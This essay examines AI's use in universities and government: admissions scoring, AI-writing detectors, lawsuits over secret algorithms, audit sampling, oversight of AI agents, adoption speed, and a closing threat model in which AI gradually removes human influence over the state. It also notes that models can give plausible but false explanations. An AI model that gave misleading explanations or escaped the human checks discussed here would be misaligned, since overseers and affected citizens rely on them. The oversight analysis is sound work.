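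In the admissions round that began in autumn 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who scored each short essay with an AI model. A second person read the essay only if the person's and the model's scores differed by more than two points on a 12-point scale, the Associated Press reported. This rule catches large disagreements but not essays that the person and the model both undervalue, and small differences can still matter when thousands of applicants have nearly equal scores. The university should also know how often its two human readers used to differ by more than two points, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model disagrees with people unusually often.

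Universities have also begun to use AI to examine their own teaching. In December 2025 The Texas Tribune reported that an official of the Texas A&M University System had asked an AI tool how many courses at one of its universities discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she slightly reworded the question. A governing board that received only one of these numbers in a report could not know that it depended on the wording.

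There is much less evidence on marking. A lecturer can paste forty essays into a chatbot unnoticed, and the students see only a mark and some comments. Suppliers publish figures on how closely their software's marks match those of human markers, but these figures don't measure how often lecturers in ordinary courses change the marks it proposes.

### Misconduct cases and AI detectors

Universities also use software to accuse students of using AI. These detectors are learned models that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Ordinary plagiarism software shows the passage a student seems to have copied, so a misconduct panel can compare the two texts. A detector produces a percentage but no original text, so the panel can't check the accusation in the same way.

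Turnitin, which sells a widely used AI detector, has claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made far fewer mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. The study shows that an average error rate can hide a large difference between groups of students. It doesn't refute Turnitin's figure, because it didn't test Turnitin's product and detectors have changed since.

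The share of accused students who are innocent can differ from the detector's error rate. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, and the detector catches 80% of those written with AI and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- If 1,000 essays were written with AI, it flags 800 of them and 90 honest ones, so about 10% of the accused are innocent.
- If only 200 were, it flags 160 of them and 98 honest ones, so 38% of the accused are innocent.

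The detector is equally good in both cases. A panel that doesn't know how common cheating is can't work out how likely a flagged student is to have cheated.

The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of which concerned AI. The university said the total was overstated. It had dismissed about a quarter of the cases after investigating them, including any based only on Turnitin's report, and had stopped using the detector in March 2025. Students told the ABC they had been asked for handwritten notes and internet search histories to prove their innocence, and some waited months for a result.

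The university's investigations corrected many accusations, so human review made a difference there, but much of the burden of that review fell on students. The number of dismissed cases is also a poor measure of the detector's errors, because a panel may clear a student who cheated or convict an innocent one who can't prove it. An ombudsman or court can learn more by asking for evidence other than the detector's percentage, such as earlier drafts or a record of the student answering questions about the essay.

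### Whether AI erodes the ability to give reasons

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the damage goes well beyond individual mistakes. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as higher education, and regard a university as an organisation that puts those norms into practice. The norms last because people apply them, argue about them and teach them to their successors. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens all of this even when it works as designed.

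They argue first that AI erodes expertise. If a system seems good enough, managers replace people with it, and those who remain get less practice and have less to pass on. If it makes mistakes, someone has to spend time finding and fixing them. Next, they say that AI cuts short deliberation, because a rule inside the software is hard to see and so hard to dispute or adapt. Software also can't replace a member of staff who would risk their career to object to a decision. Finally, they say that AI isolates people, who turn to a machine for help they used to get from colleagues and become worse at handling disagreement.

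If all this happened in an admissions office, the staff would no longer know how to judge an application, would not have discussed the criteria, and could not explain a rejection to the senate. Hartzog and Silbey add that, in universities, AI produces middling ideas, favours questions with numerical answers and makes students trust their teachers less. They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

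The evidence for lost expertise is still weak. Hartzog and Silbey rely partly on a survey in which office workers described their own mental effort, and they call this field of research "nascent". People who report thinking less hard may still be able to do the job. GRADE is a better test for a university, because the department dropped it after seven years and still had to choose doctoral students. That counts against the idea that a committee soon forgets how to do its work, though nobody seems to have compared the committee's judgement before and after GRADE. People also still decided the doubtful cases while GRADE was in use, so they kept practising on the hardest ones.

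The A-level model supports both sides of the argument about deliberation. Ofqual had to explain in writing how it would treat small classes and why it rejected the alternatives. Thousands of teachers grading on their own would not have produced such a record. But Ofqual's discussion was about groups of students, and nobody had to consider whether the student ranked 35th out of 35 deserved to fail. Hartzog and Silbey worry about the loss of this kind of reflection.

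Hartzog and Silbey's argument that AI isolates people is their weakest. They cite a survey of employees who had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues, in which 42% came to trust the sender less. In another survey, half of school pupils said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Neither survey measured whether an organisation could still explain its decisions. Hartzog and Silbey also mention Northeastern University as a place where AI replaced professors. There, a student noticed that her lecturer had prepared course materials with ChatGPT and asked for her tuition fees back. This is good evidence of lost trust, but the lecturer was still teaching the course.

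### Whether academic self-government slows the change

Defenders can reply that universities are unusually hard to change from above. A senate can reject a system, students can appeal, and academics care about their reputation with colleagues elsewhere. Hartzog and Silbey themselves give the example of companies that offered law schools cheap access to legal databases if they trained students to use them. Universities responded by building free public collections of legal materials.

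The law schools, however, were reacting to an offer that everyone could see. A senate can vote on a contract for an admissions model, but it has little control over how lecturers use AI in their own work. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of academics in the United Kingdom in which some handed tasks to AI because they thought them unworthy of their personal attention. Professional norms offer little protection against a change that the professionals want, at least if nobody asks them to defend it to colleagues.

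The Australian students could answer the university's accusations because they knew what they were, but applicants who never learn that a model scored them have nothing specific to appeal against. Outsiders also contributed a good deal to the known reversals, including protesters in England and critics on Twitter in the Texas case. University senates may have stopped other systems before anyone used them, but such decisions rarely make the news, so the public cases probably understate how much academic self-government achieves.

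Hartzog and Silbey also consider Schmitz and Bryson's proposal to design AI systems so that humans remain accountable and can check the results. They accept that this might work in theory, but expect money and deadlines to prevent it in practice. A university could test this forecast. Its senate could ask staff to explain a sample of their old admissions decisions without consulting any AI output, and have the explanations compared with notes made at the time. If departments that rely on AI did clearly worse than similar departments that don't, and had done no worse before they adopted it, Hartzog and Silbey would have much stronger evidence for their forecast.

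## Whether courts, auditors and legislatures can still check the work

A university can often reject an applicant without giving detailed reasons, but public bodies must usually explain their decisions, keep records and submit to audit. A judge can strike down a decision that has no adequate explanation. Defenders of automation can therefore argue that the law already prevents opaque government, because an agency made opaque by its software would keep losing cases until it changed the software.

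Courts have also long overseen work they don't fully understand. The American legal scholar Caputo traces this practice to the railways. Congress created an expert commission in 1887 because legislators and judges could not work out what a fair freight rate was. By 1913 the Supreme Court had decided that judges would not redo the commission's analysis, but would check that it had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. As later agencies dealt with harder science, judges relied on procedure even more. During a case about industrial emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

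This method works only if the record contains the real reasons. Several lawsuits have tested what judges do when it doesn't.

### Lawsuits over secret software

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to find people who might be defrauding the tax or benefits system. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. A risk model gave points for each suspicious sign. Anyone who scored above a threshold could be put in a register for two years, and the authorities did not have to tell them.

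A coalition of civil-rights groups sued the Dutch government over SyRI in March 2018. The groups argued that it used self-learning software, while the government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing files. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court said it could not tell who was right, because the government had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators. The government withheld them because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also said that an inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges had not seen that work either.

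The court held this secrecy against the government. SyRI had been used only in "problem districts", and without seeing the model nobody could check whether it discriminated against poor people or immigrants. In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. But it refused to order the government to disclose the models, partly because the claimants could use a separate procedure for that. The lawsuit ended SyRI without establishing how it worked.

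The ruling did not affect other fraud-detection systems. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify legislation of this kind, and it did not regard risk profiles as unlawful in themselves. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

The Dutch parliament gave SyRI its legal basis in 2014. The legislation did not describe how the risk model worked, and it left room for self-learning software. A legislature can demand such a description before it votes, which is much easier than obtaining one afterwards.

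The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly with scores from a private company, SAS. SAS's software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups, so a teacher at −2.01 was in a lower group than one at −1.99, although the gap between their scores was meaningless. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

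Nine teachers and their union sued the school district in 2014. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS, the company that calculated the teachers' scores, kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it never verified the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce them. The district would not correct a single score, because SAS would have to recalculate every teacher's score at the district's expense, and other teachers' results might change.

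The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the controllers' urine samples, so they could not have the samples retested, and an appeal court had overturned the dismissals. In May 2017 the judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He wrote that if an agency bases dismissals on secret algorithms incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets intact.

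The parties settled before trial, as Education Week (2017) reported in October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not independently test.

In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who receives help with energy bills. Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code and was refused for years. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code and held that national security and intellectual property are not automatic reasons for secrecy. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the organisation had already found significant errors in 2019, before it had access to the full code. Outsiders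 can therefore sometimes find faults in a program without reading all its code, though the code should help them look for others.

| | SyRI | Houston's teacher scores | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Select people for fraud investigations | Rate teachers | Decide who gets help with energy bills |
| **Access to the software** | None for the claimants or the court | Limited access for the teachers' expert | The subject of the lawsuit |
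| **Result** | Legislation not binding, model still secret | Settlement after a ruling on unfair procedure | Government must release the code |
| **Time from first legal step** | 22 months | Almost three and a half years | About seven years |

A lawsuit may also lead to disclosure before the court rules. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, describes its case against the family benefits fund, which scores claimants to decide whom to check. The group sued in October 2024, and the fund released the code of its current model in January 2026, after earlier refusing to. The court had not yet ruled, so we can't be sure the lawsuit was the reason.

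### What judges can decide without the code

Judges can often find a fault in the procedure around the software. In January 2025 the British High Court ruled on a program that automatically approved landlords' requests for deductions from tenants' benefits. One tenant was in a dispute with his landlord over repairs. The benefits department paid the landlord £460 of his benefit for rent and £44 for alleged arrears without consulting him. The judge found it unfair that tenants had no chance to object, according to *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*, a Guardian report copied by News Sniffer. He also saw a "real possibility" that the computer was directing officials to approve the requests. That possibility matches the second proposition, that officials who sign no longer decide. The judge did not have to study any code to see it.

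Another British court dealt with a program that counted two monthly wages as one month's income if both arrived in the same assessment period. The department argued that fixing it would cost too much, but Privacy International reports that the court found the failure to fix it irrational and therefore unlawful. The American judge who ruled on the humanities grants in 2026 concluded that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to direct the cuts, according to JBizNews' *Judge Issues Scathing 143-Page Ruling Against DOGE for Using ChatGPT* (2026), so she also didn't need to know how ChatGPT worked.

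Access to code depends on the country. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a legal analysis of an invented dispute, describes a legal system in which an administrative court can replace an unlawful decision with its own but can't make the authority hand over source code. In another invented dispute, *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), an authority may withhold an algorithm if it can show that the algorithm is a state or trade secret. Some governments claim more secrecy than the law allows. EPIC's *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing* reports that the Arkansas employment agency tried to withhold records of its fraud detection by presenting itself as a law-enforcement body, an argument the state's Supreme Court rejected.

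So the argument from accountability is right that courts don't have to accept "the computer decided" as a reason. But a fair procedure can still produce an inaccurate result. The Houston teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal, but they lost on that point because the US constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". An agency may also defeat a legal challenge by calling a score one factor among several. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a computerised risk assessment in sentencing because the assessment did not determine the sentence.

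Most decisions never reach a judge. The union in Houston identified twelve members whose contracts the district had tried to end because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal hearing, so anyone who counted only contested dismissals would have concluded that the scores had done no harm.

### Duties to test and explain

Rules that apply before anyone sues could protect such people better. In the United States, the main one is Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency must:

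- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely effects;
- monitor it in operation;
- train the staff who use it;
- make sure that people can oversee it and intervene;
- offer those affected a way to appeal;
- consult users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work, and limited pilots can be exempt.

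An agency also has to recognise a high-impact use before it can comply, and agencies have a poor record of doing so. The IRS had overlooked some of its AI tools, and agencies withheld the label from many uses that the rules presume to be high-impact. Each decision to withhold the label may have been correct, but it also spared the agency extra work. Claimants can't easily enforce the memorandum either. Caputo argues that such requirements need a basis in administrative law before people can rely on them in court.

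The written rules of the EU's AI Act go further. Under the Act, many systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum or university admission count as high-risk. An authority that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them. The authority must also assess the risks to their fundamental rights before it first uses the system. Suppliers must design their systems so that the people who oversee them remain aware of automation bias.

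If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, the Act also gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop worker who lost her claim for help with her rent would learn that a fraud score had triggered the investigation and that she had missed the deadline for documents. She might not learn that the combination of her recent move and her brother's registration had raised the score so much.

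None of this helps her yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Her right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it is of little use until those duties apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they already had. In the meantime, she can rely on the GDPR, which the EU Court of Justice has interpreted generously in credit-score cases.

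Even when the rules apply, a supplier can avoid the high-risk category if its system only performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. It might argue that a program that ranks the documents in a claimant's file qualifies, even though ranking a neighbour's letter ninth could decide the outcome.

### How many files an auditor must read

An auditor doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit and can check a random sample when there are too many files to read. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year and 1% of the files contain a fault. Each file drawn has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* files are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 files. At 20 minutes a file, reading 299 files takes about 100 hours and gives the auditor a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty file.

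That assumes the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only half of them, each draw has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, so the auditor needs 598 files and about 200 hours. If the software has removed the decisive letter from the file and left no trace of it, the auditor will recognise none of these faults, and no sample will be large enough.

The result is also easy to misread. If an auditor who never misses a fault finds none in 299 files, up to 1% of all files, or 1,000 claims, could still be faulty. If the auditor finds one faulty file, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%.

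Choosing the right files can save far more work than reading faster. Say all 1,000 faults affect the 4,000 claimants who have casual jobs, so one in four of their files is wrong. An auditor who draws only from this group needs just 11 files for a 95% chance of finding a fault. The random sample of 299 would include about 12 of these claimants, and the other 287 files would contain no faults. But the auditor must already suspect that the faults affect casual workers, so complaints and separate results for each group are useful even when they prove nothing by themselves.

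Software updates increase the number of files an auditor must check. If the supplier updates the model three times in a year, the files come from four versions. To be equally sure about each version, the auditor needs 4 × 299 files, or 1,196. Without a record of the updates, the auditor wouldn't know which version had produced which file.

### Caputo's proposals

Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. He describes a trap in which governments need expertise to deal with new technology, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for outsiders to follow what they do. American law responded with more procedure, which became hard to follow too. For example, a recent revision of the air standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction.

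Earlier office technology produced more records for people to read, but Caputo argues that AI can also help people read them. A legislator might ask which assumption a forecast depends on most and get an answer that cites the record, without first hiring a specialist. Caputo also makes three proposals for opening agencies' own use of AI to review.

An agency would first have to keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's task and data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and every change to it. It would also name the official responsible and record whether staff depart from the system's advice in practice. Agencies already produce some of this under OMB's guidance, but the dossier would join the official record, so a claimant could challenge a gap in it. If the agency left something out because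 a supplier kept it secret, it would have to state what was missing and why.

Caputo would also require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects when it makes a material change to a model, because such a change can alter the rule the office applies even if the rule's wording stays the same. If the update in effect changed a binding rule, the ordinary procedure for amending rules would apply. To judge whether a change is material, he would look at changes in outcomes, the factors that drive them, the groups affected and the model's basic design, but he doesn't set a threshold. The choice of measure matters. For example, an office could refuse 10,000 claims both before and after an update, while refusals among people who have recently moved rise from 500 to 1,500. An office that tracked only the total would miss that increase.

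Finally, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Claimants could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency without proper audits. If a flawed system handled millions of cases, Caputo would often have the court order a repair without cancelling every decision, since many would be correct.

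The Houston district would have failed this test because nobody had audited the scores. SyRI is a harder case. The government could point to a validated model, but the inspectorate that validated it also analysed the data, could take part in SyRI projects, and had a seat on the body that advised on them. The outcome would depend on how strictly judges understood "independent", and Caputo's rule would have protected SyRI if they accepted the inspectorate's validation.

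Deference also favors the agency over the individual, because a system can pass its audit and still be wrong about one claimant. Caputo's procedure would therefore have to allow a proper appeal on the facts.

He says his proposals will work only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. Otherwise, he concedes, the dossier would be another layer of paperwork. Audit costs give him some support, since a €200,000 audit comes to €20 a decision for a system that handles 10,000 cases and 20 cents for one that handles a million. But someone has to repeat at least part of the audit after each material change, so a system that its supplier updates every month could cost far more to oversee than a larger one that stays the same.

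### When overseers need AI to check AI

One objection is that Caputo's overseers would depend on the same kind of technology they are supposed to check. If a court can't follow a language model's reasons, it gains little from another language model's summary of them. Caputo himself warns that models can produce plausible but false explanations, that suppliers may resist audits, and that an agency could design a public chatbot to stress the benefits of its proposals and play down the drawbacks.

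The danger is greatest when the auditor's model makes the same errors as the office's model. Suppose the office's model gets 1,000 of 100,000 files wrong, and the auditor's model normally detects 90% of errors, so it would be expected to miss 100. But 600 of the errors come from a type of payslip that both models misread, perhaps because they share a supplier. The auditor's model then finds none of those 600 and 360 of the other 400, so it misses 640. Its certified detection rate would still be 90% if its test files contained no payslips of this type.

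People can limit this dependence by checking some of the files that the auditor's model passed. If 640 of those 99,640 files are faulty, a reader who recognises every fault would need to check 465 files at random for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take one person a few weeks. This check requires original documents and staff who can still decide a case without AI. An audit office that lets those skills disappear would have to rely on AI alone to check AI.

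Caputo's answer is similar. Courts would rely on auditors and auditors on technical tests, but anyone could compare the results with what happened afterwards. He also thinks that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it. This is true of a sum or a quotation, but less true of a judgement about whether a claimant's brother really lives with her, because checking that means repeating much of the original work.

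The objection is much stronger against some of Caputo's ideas than others. People can read a dossier, count refusals and test a model with invented files, using ordinary statistics. Caputo also hopes that methods for reading a model's internal calculations may one day let courts verify its actual reasons. He calls this speculative, and an overseer shouldn't approve a system today based on that hope.

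### Whether responsibility can stay with officials

Even with better checks, someone has to answer for what they find. Schmitz and Bryson propose treating AI as part of the institution's structure, like its hierarchy, its forms and its rules about who signs what. When a form leads to a bad decision, people hold responsible whoever designed it or chose to use it, not the form. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people tend to picture AI in an office as either a tool or something like a colleague, and that both pictures are wrong. A tool has one purpose and a user who directs it, whereas current AI systems handle many tasks and come from a few large suppliers. Software also can't take the blame for a decision, as a colleague can.

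They set three conditions for introducing AI. Responsibility must run through identifiable people up to elected politicians. The staff it supports must be able to verify that it works correctly. And it must not weaken the institution's ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability. The last condition covers dependence on a supplier, which might go bankrupt, lose interest in the product, or use a government's reliance as leverage.

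This is a sound answer to the idea that AI must leave nobody responsible. Houston's school board had approved the policy on scores and could have been held responsible for it from the first day. But the district failed the second condition, because it could not check a single score. A government can always name a responsible official so that claimants know whom to blame, but this does nothing to prevent the next mistake unless the official can find out what the system does.

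### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents make that condition harder to meet because, once an official starts them, they take many steps before producing a result. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency to examine whether public bodies were ready for such agents.

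Oversight in these agencies usually meant getting approval, and it mostly stopped once approval was given. Project teams went to the data protection or security unit when they started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Those units could veto a project, and some teams scaled back their plans before asking. Only one official knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI.

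This suits software that does the same thing every day, but an agent may choose different steps for each case. An agent that handles 1,000 claims a day in 12 steps each takes 12,000 steps, more than any approval unit can discuss. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that departments using agents must do much of the continuous oversight themselves, with central coordination. Department staff know what a proper decision looks like. At a minute per step, they could check one in a hundred of these steps in two hours a day.

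According to the interviews, the same staff are often overworked and have little technical training, so they may see the task as another burden. The researchers also warn that the technology may influence the judgement of people who both use and oversee it, so they favour keeping some central control.

Six people can't represent German administration, let alone administration in other countries. They had all attended a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues. The study covered existing arrangements for digital projects and did not measure how well anyone oversaw a working agent. It therefore gives stronger evidence that approval procedures need to change than that the proposed replacement would work. An agency could test the replacement by planting faulty steps in an agent's log, much as an auditor plants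 errors in case files, and counting how many its staff notice.

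## How fast institutions automate, and whether they can go back

Overseers need time to plant errors, train reviewers and change approval procedures. They have that time if institutions adopt AI over decades, but not if software takes over most paperwork within a few years. A late response does less harm if an institution can return to its earlier methods. The first proposition therefore depends partly on how fast institutions automate, and the fourth on whether anyone can reverse the change.

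### The argument from inertia

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will change society slowly. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits then adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first step.

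Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Similarly, the Dutch student grants agency took about twenty years to go from its first computers to fully automatic decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, which adds up a small number of weighted facts about a person. Complex models were rare, largely because they are harder to test before use.

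One of their examples is a tool that Epic, an American hospital software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. The risk of such faults is a reason for a careful institution to wait, but some hospitals were using the tool before anyone found this one.

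The list of 50 uses suggests that institutions were slow to adopt modern AI for important decisions, which counts against Harari's forecast. But a regression that scores defendants or families is already a learned model, so software may shape many decisions without further technical progress. The old methods make the third proposition less likely, because an auditor can read a short list of weights.

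Regulation and liability slow adoption too. Regulators check medical devices before hospitals can use them, and a doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot can face a malpractice claim. But such rules can be postponed, as the EU has already done with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### Why government projects stall

Public bodies also struggle to introduce software they have already decided to buy. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer and founder of the public-services organization Code for America, blames a decline in state capacity. She defines this as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. The same year, in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, she told the US Senate that if AI improves services, the main reason won't be how tightly the government constrains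 its use.

The website for buying health insurance under President Obama's reform famously failed at launch. It served eight people on its first day, according to Statecraft's interview *How to Actually Implement a Policy*. The agency had two or three years to build the site, and finding a new supplier could take so long that the agency more or less had to choose a company already under contract.

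An institution can also spend years and large sums on a new system that it may never use. Cicero Institute's *Government Modernization Is Not a Software Problem* cites an August 2025 Reuters investigation into two Pentagon personnel systems. After 12 years and well over US$800 million, both were nearly complete, but the department might still scrap them and start again.

Even a model that works may change very little. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of software that looked for fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that it had correctly identified firms that did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings. An inventory would list this system as deployed, and its accuracy would look excellent, yet the department would have made many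 of the same decisions without it.

These examples are good evidence that large, planned projects move slowly, but weaker evidence about how fast an office will adopt a chatbot that comes with software it already uses. An official can paste a letter into the chatbot without anyone in the office having to specify it, build it or connect it to the old database first.

### What adoption figures measure

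In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

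All these figures are at least a year old, and use may have grown a good deal since. The share of working hours spent using AI is also a poor measure of its power over decisions. Suppose 50 officials in a benefits office work 37.5 hours each in a week, a combined 1,875 hours, and decide 2,000 claims. If they spend one minute per claim reading a language model's summary, they use AI for about 33 hours, or 1.8% of their working time, which is well within the range for 2024. But if they read only the summary, the model has chosen the evidence for every decision.

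Government targets, by contrast, can overstate how much is automated. Suppose a government promises to have AI agents run half of its 100 services. If the ten largest services handle 90% of all cases, it can keep the promise by automating the 50 smallest, which together handle less than 10%. An overseer should ask what share of cases the agents decide and how many of those they refuse.

### What could make adoption faster

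Procurement rules, consultations and approval committees slow adoption only if a government follows them. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before causing harm. An official with a private chatbot account, or a small team with political backing such as DOGE, doesn't need to reorganise an institution before causing harm either.

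The reply also suggests why governments take such shortcuts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American state as so hampered by accumulated veto points and procedure that unilateral executive action becomes attractive. If they are right, slow procedures don't reliably protect an institution from hasty automation, because frustrated politicians may bypass them.

Staff cuts add to the pressure to automate. The Trump administration promoted AI across the executive branch while the federal workforce was shrinking. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* describes measures such as a recruitment scheme for technologists and pooled purchasing, which could shorten one of the delays that held up earlier projects. A passage reproduced in Lambert's blog post of the same title puts the reduction in staff at about 250,000. An office with a third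 fewer caseworkers and the same number of claimants has a strong reason to let software draft decisions, even if nobody has tested the software properly.

The cuts also removed people who could have made the software work. According to the passage in Lambert's post, about a quarter of the government's job listings for AI specialists had appeared since the start of 2024. Many of those recruits were still on probation in February 2025, which made them much easier to dismiss. The government also closed 18F, a small agency that built digital services for other departments. Losing these staff may slow adoption, but it can also leave an office using AI that nobody there understands.

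AI systems have improved much faster than offices have. Bullock and colleagues report that the best score on a test of competition mathematics rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023. Systems can also complete longer tasks than before, but the length of those tasks can overstate how useful the systems are in an office. If a system completes half of its one-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in any minute, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less. To complete 99% of one-hour tasks, it would have to complete half of its 69-hour tasks.

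Closing that gap would take about six doublings of task length, or two years if the length doubled every four months. On these assumptions, rejecting today's agent as unreliable delays automation by only about two years, whereas electrification took decades. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real failures aren't spread evenly over time and an office also needs to know which 1% of cases went wrong.

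Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt slowly even if AI advances quickly. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they argued in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near achieving that. An overseer should check that judgement against what AI companies have reported since.

People outside an institution can also push it to automate faster. If claimants use chatbots to write appeals, an office that received 4,000 appeals a year might receive 12,000. It could hire more staff, simplify its rules or use a model to read the appeals, and the model would often be the quickest to arrange. Waiting can also be risky. Bullock and colleagues warn that the state could lose legitimacy if powerful AI spreads quickly among companies and citizens while the state falls behind.

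Institutional inertia makes a sudden takeover of all paperwork unlikely, but people may not notice a gradual one. Dutch politicians, for example, never explicitly debated whether automating student grants was desirable. Each step may be too small to put on a legislature's agenda.

### The argument that the change would be permanent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a gradual change could still end in a permanent loss of human influence. No AI system has to plan a takeover, and each one may do what its owner asks. Their argument about the state runs as follows:

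1. Governments need people as taxpayers, staff and soldiers. This gives them a reason to educate citizens, keep them reasonably content and grant them political rights.
2. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, so even a dictator can't antagonise them without limit.
3. AI takes over much of this work. Governments collect more of their revenue from the profits of AI and less from wages, and software does more of the administration and policing.
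4. Competition rewards the replacement. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on people falls behind its rivals.
5. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. Its decisions may be too complex for people to review without using still more AI.
6. Citizens who want to reverse the change no longer have much that the state needs, so they have little to bargain with.

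The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on AI profits to behave similarly.

Norway complicates this comparison because it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. It had democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. Today's democracies would also have established courts and parliaments before they received AI revenue. But Norway still taxes wages and employs human officials, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens to pay taxes or run the administration.

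Pensioners are another difficulty, because governments court them for their votes even though most no longer work for the state or serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues count voting as a form of human control, but think the state's practical dependence on people may matter more. The example of pensioners can't settle which matters more, because the officials who count their votes and the soldiers who accept the result are still human.

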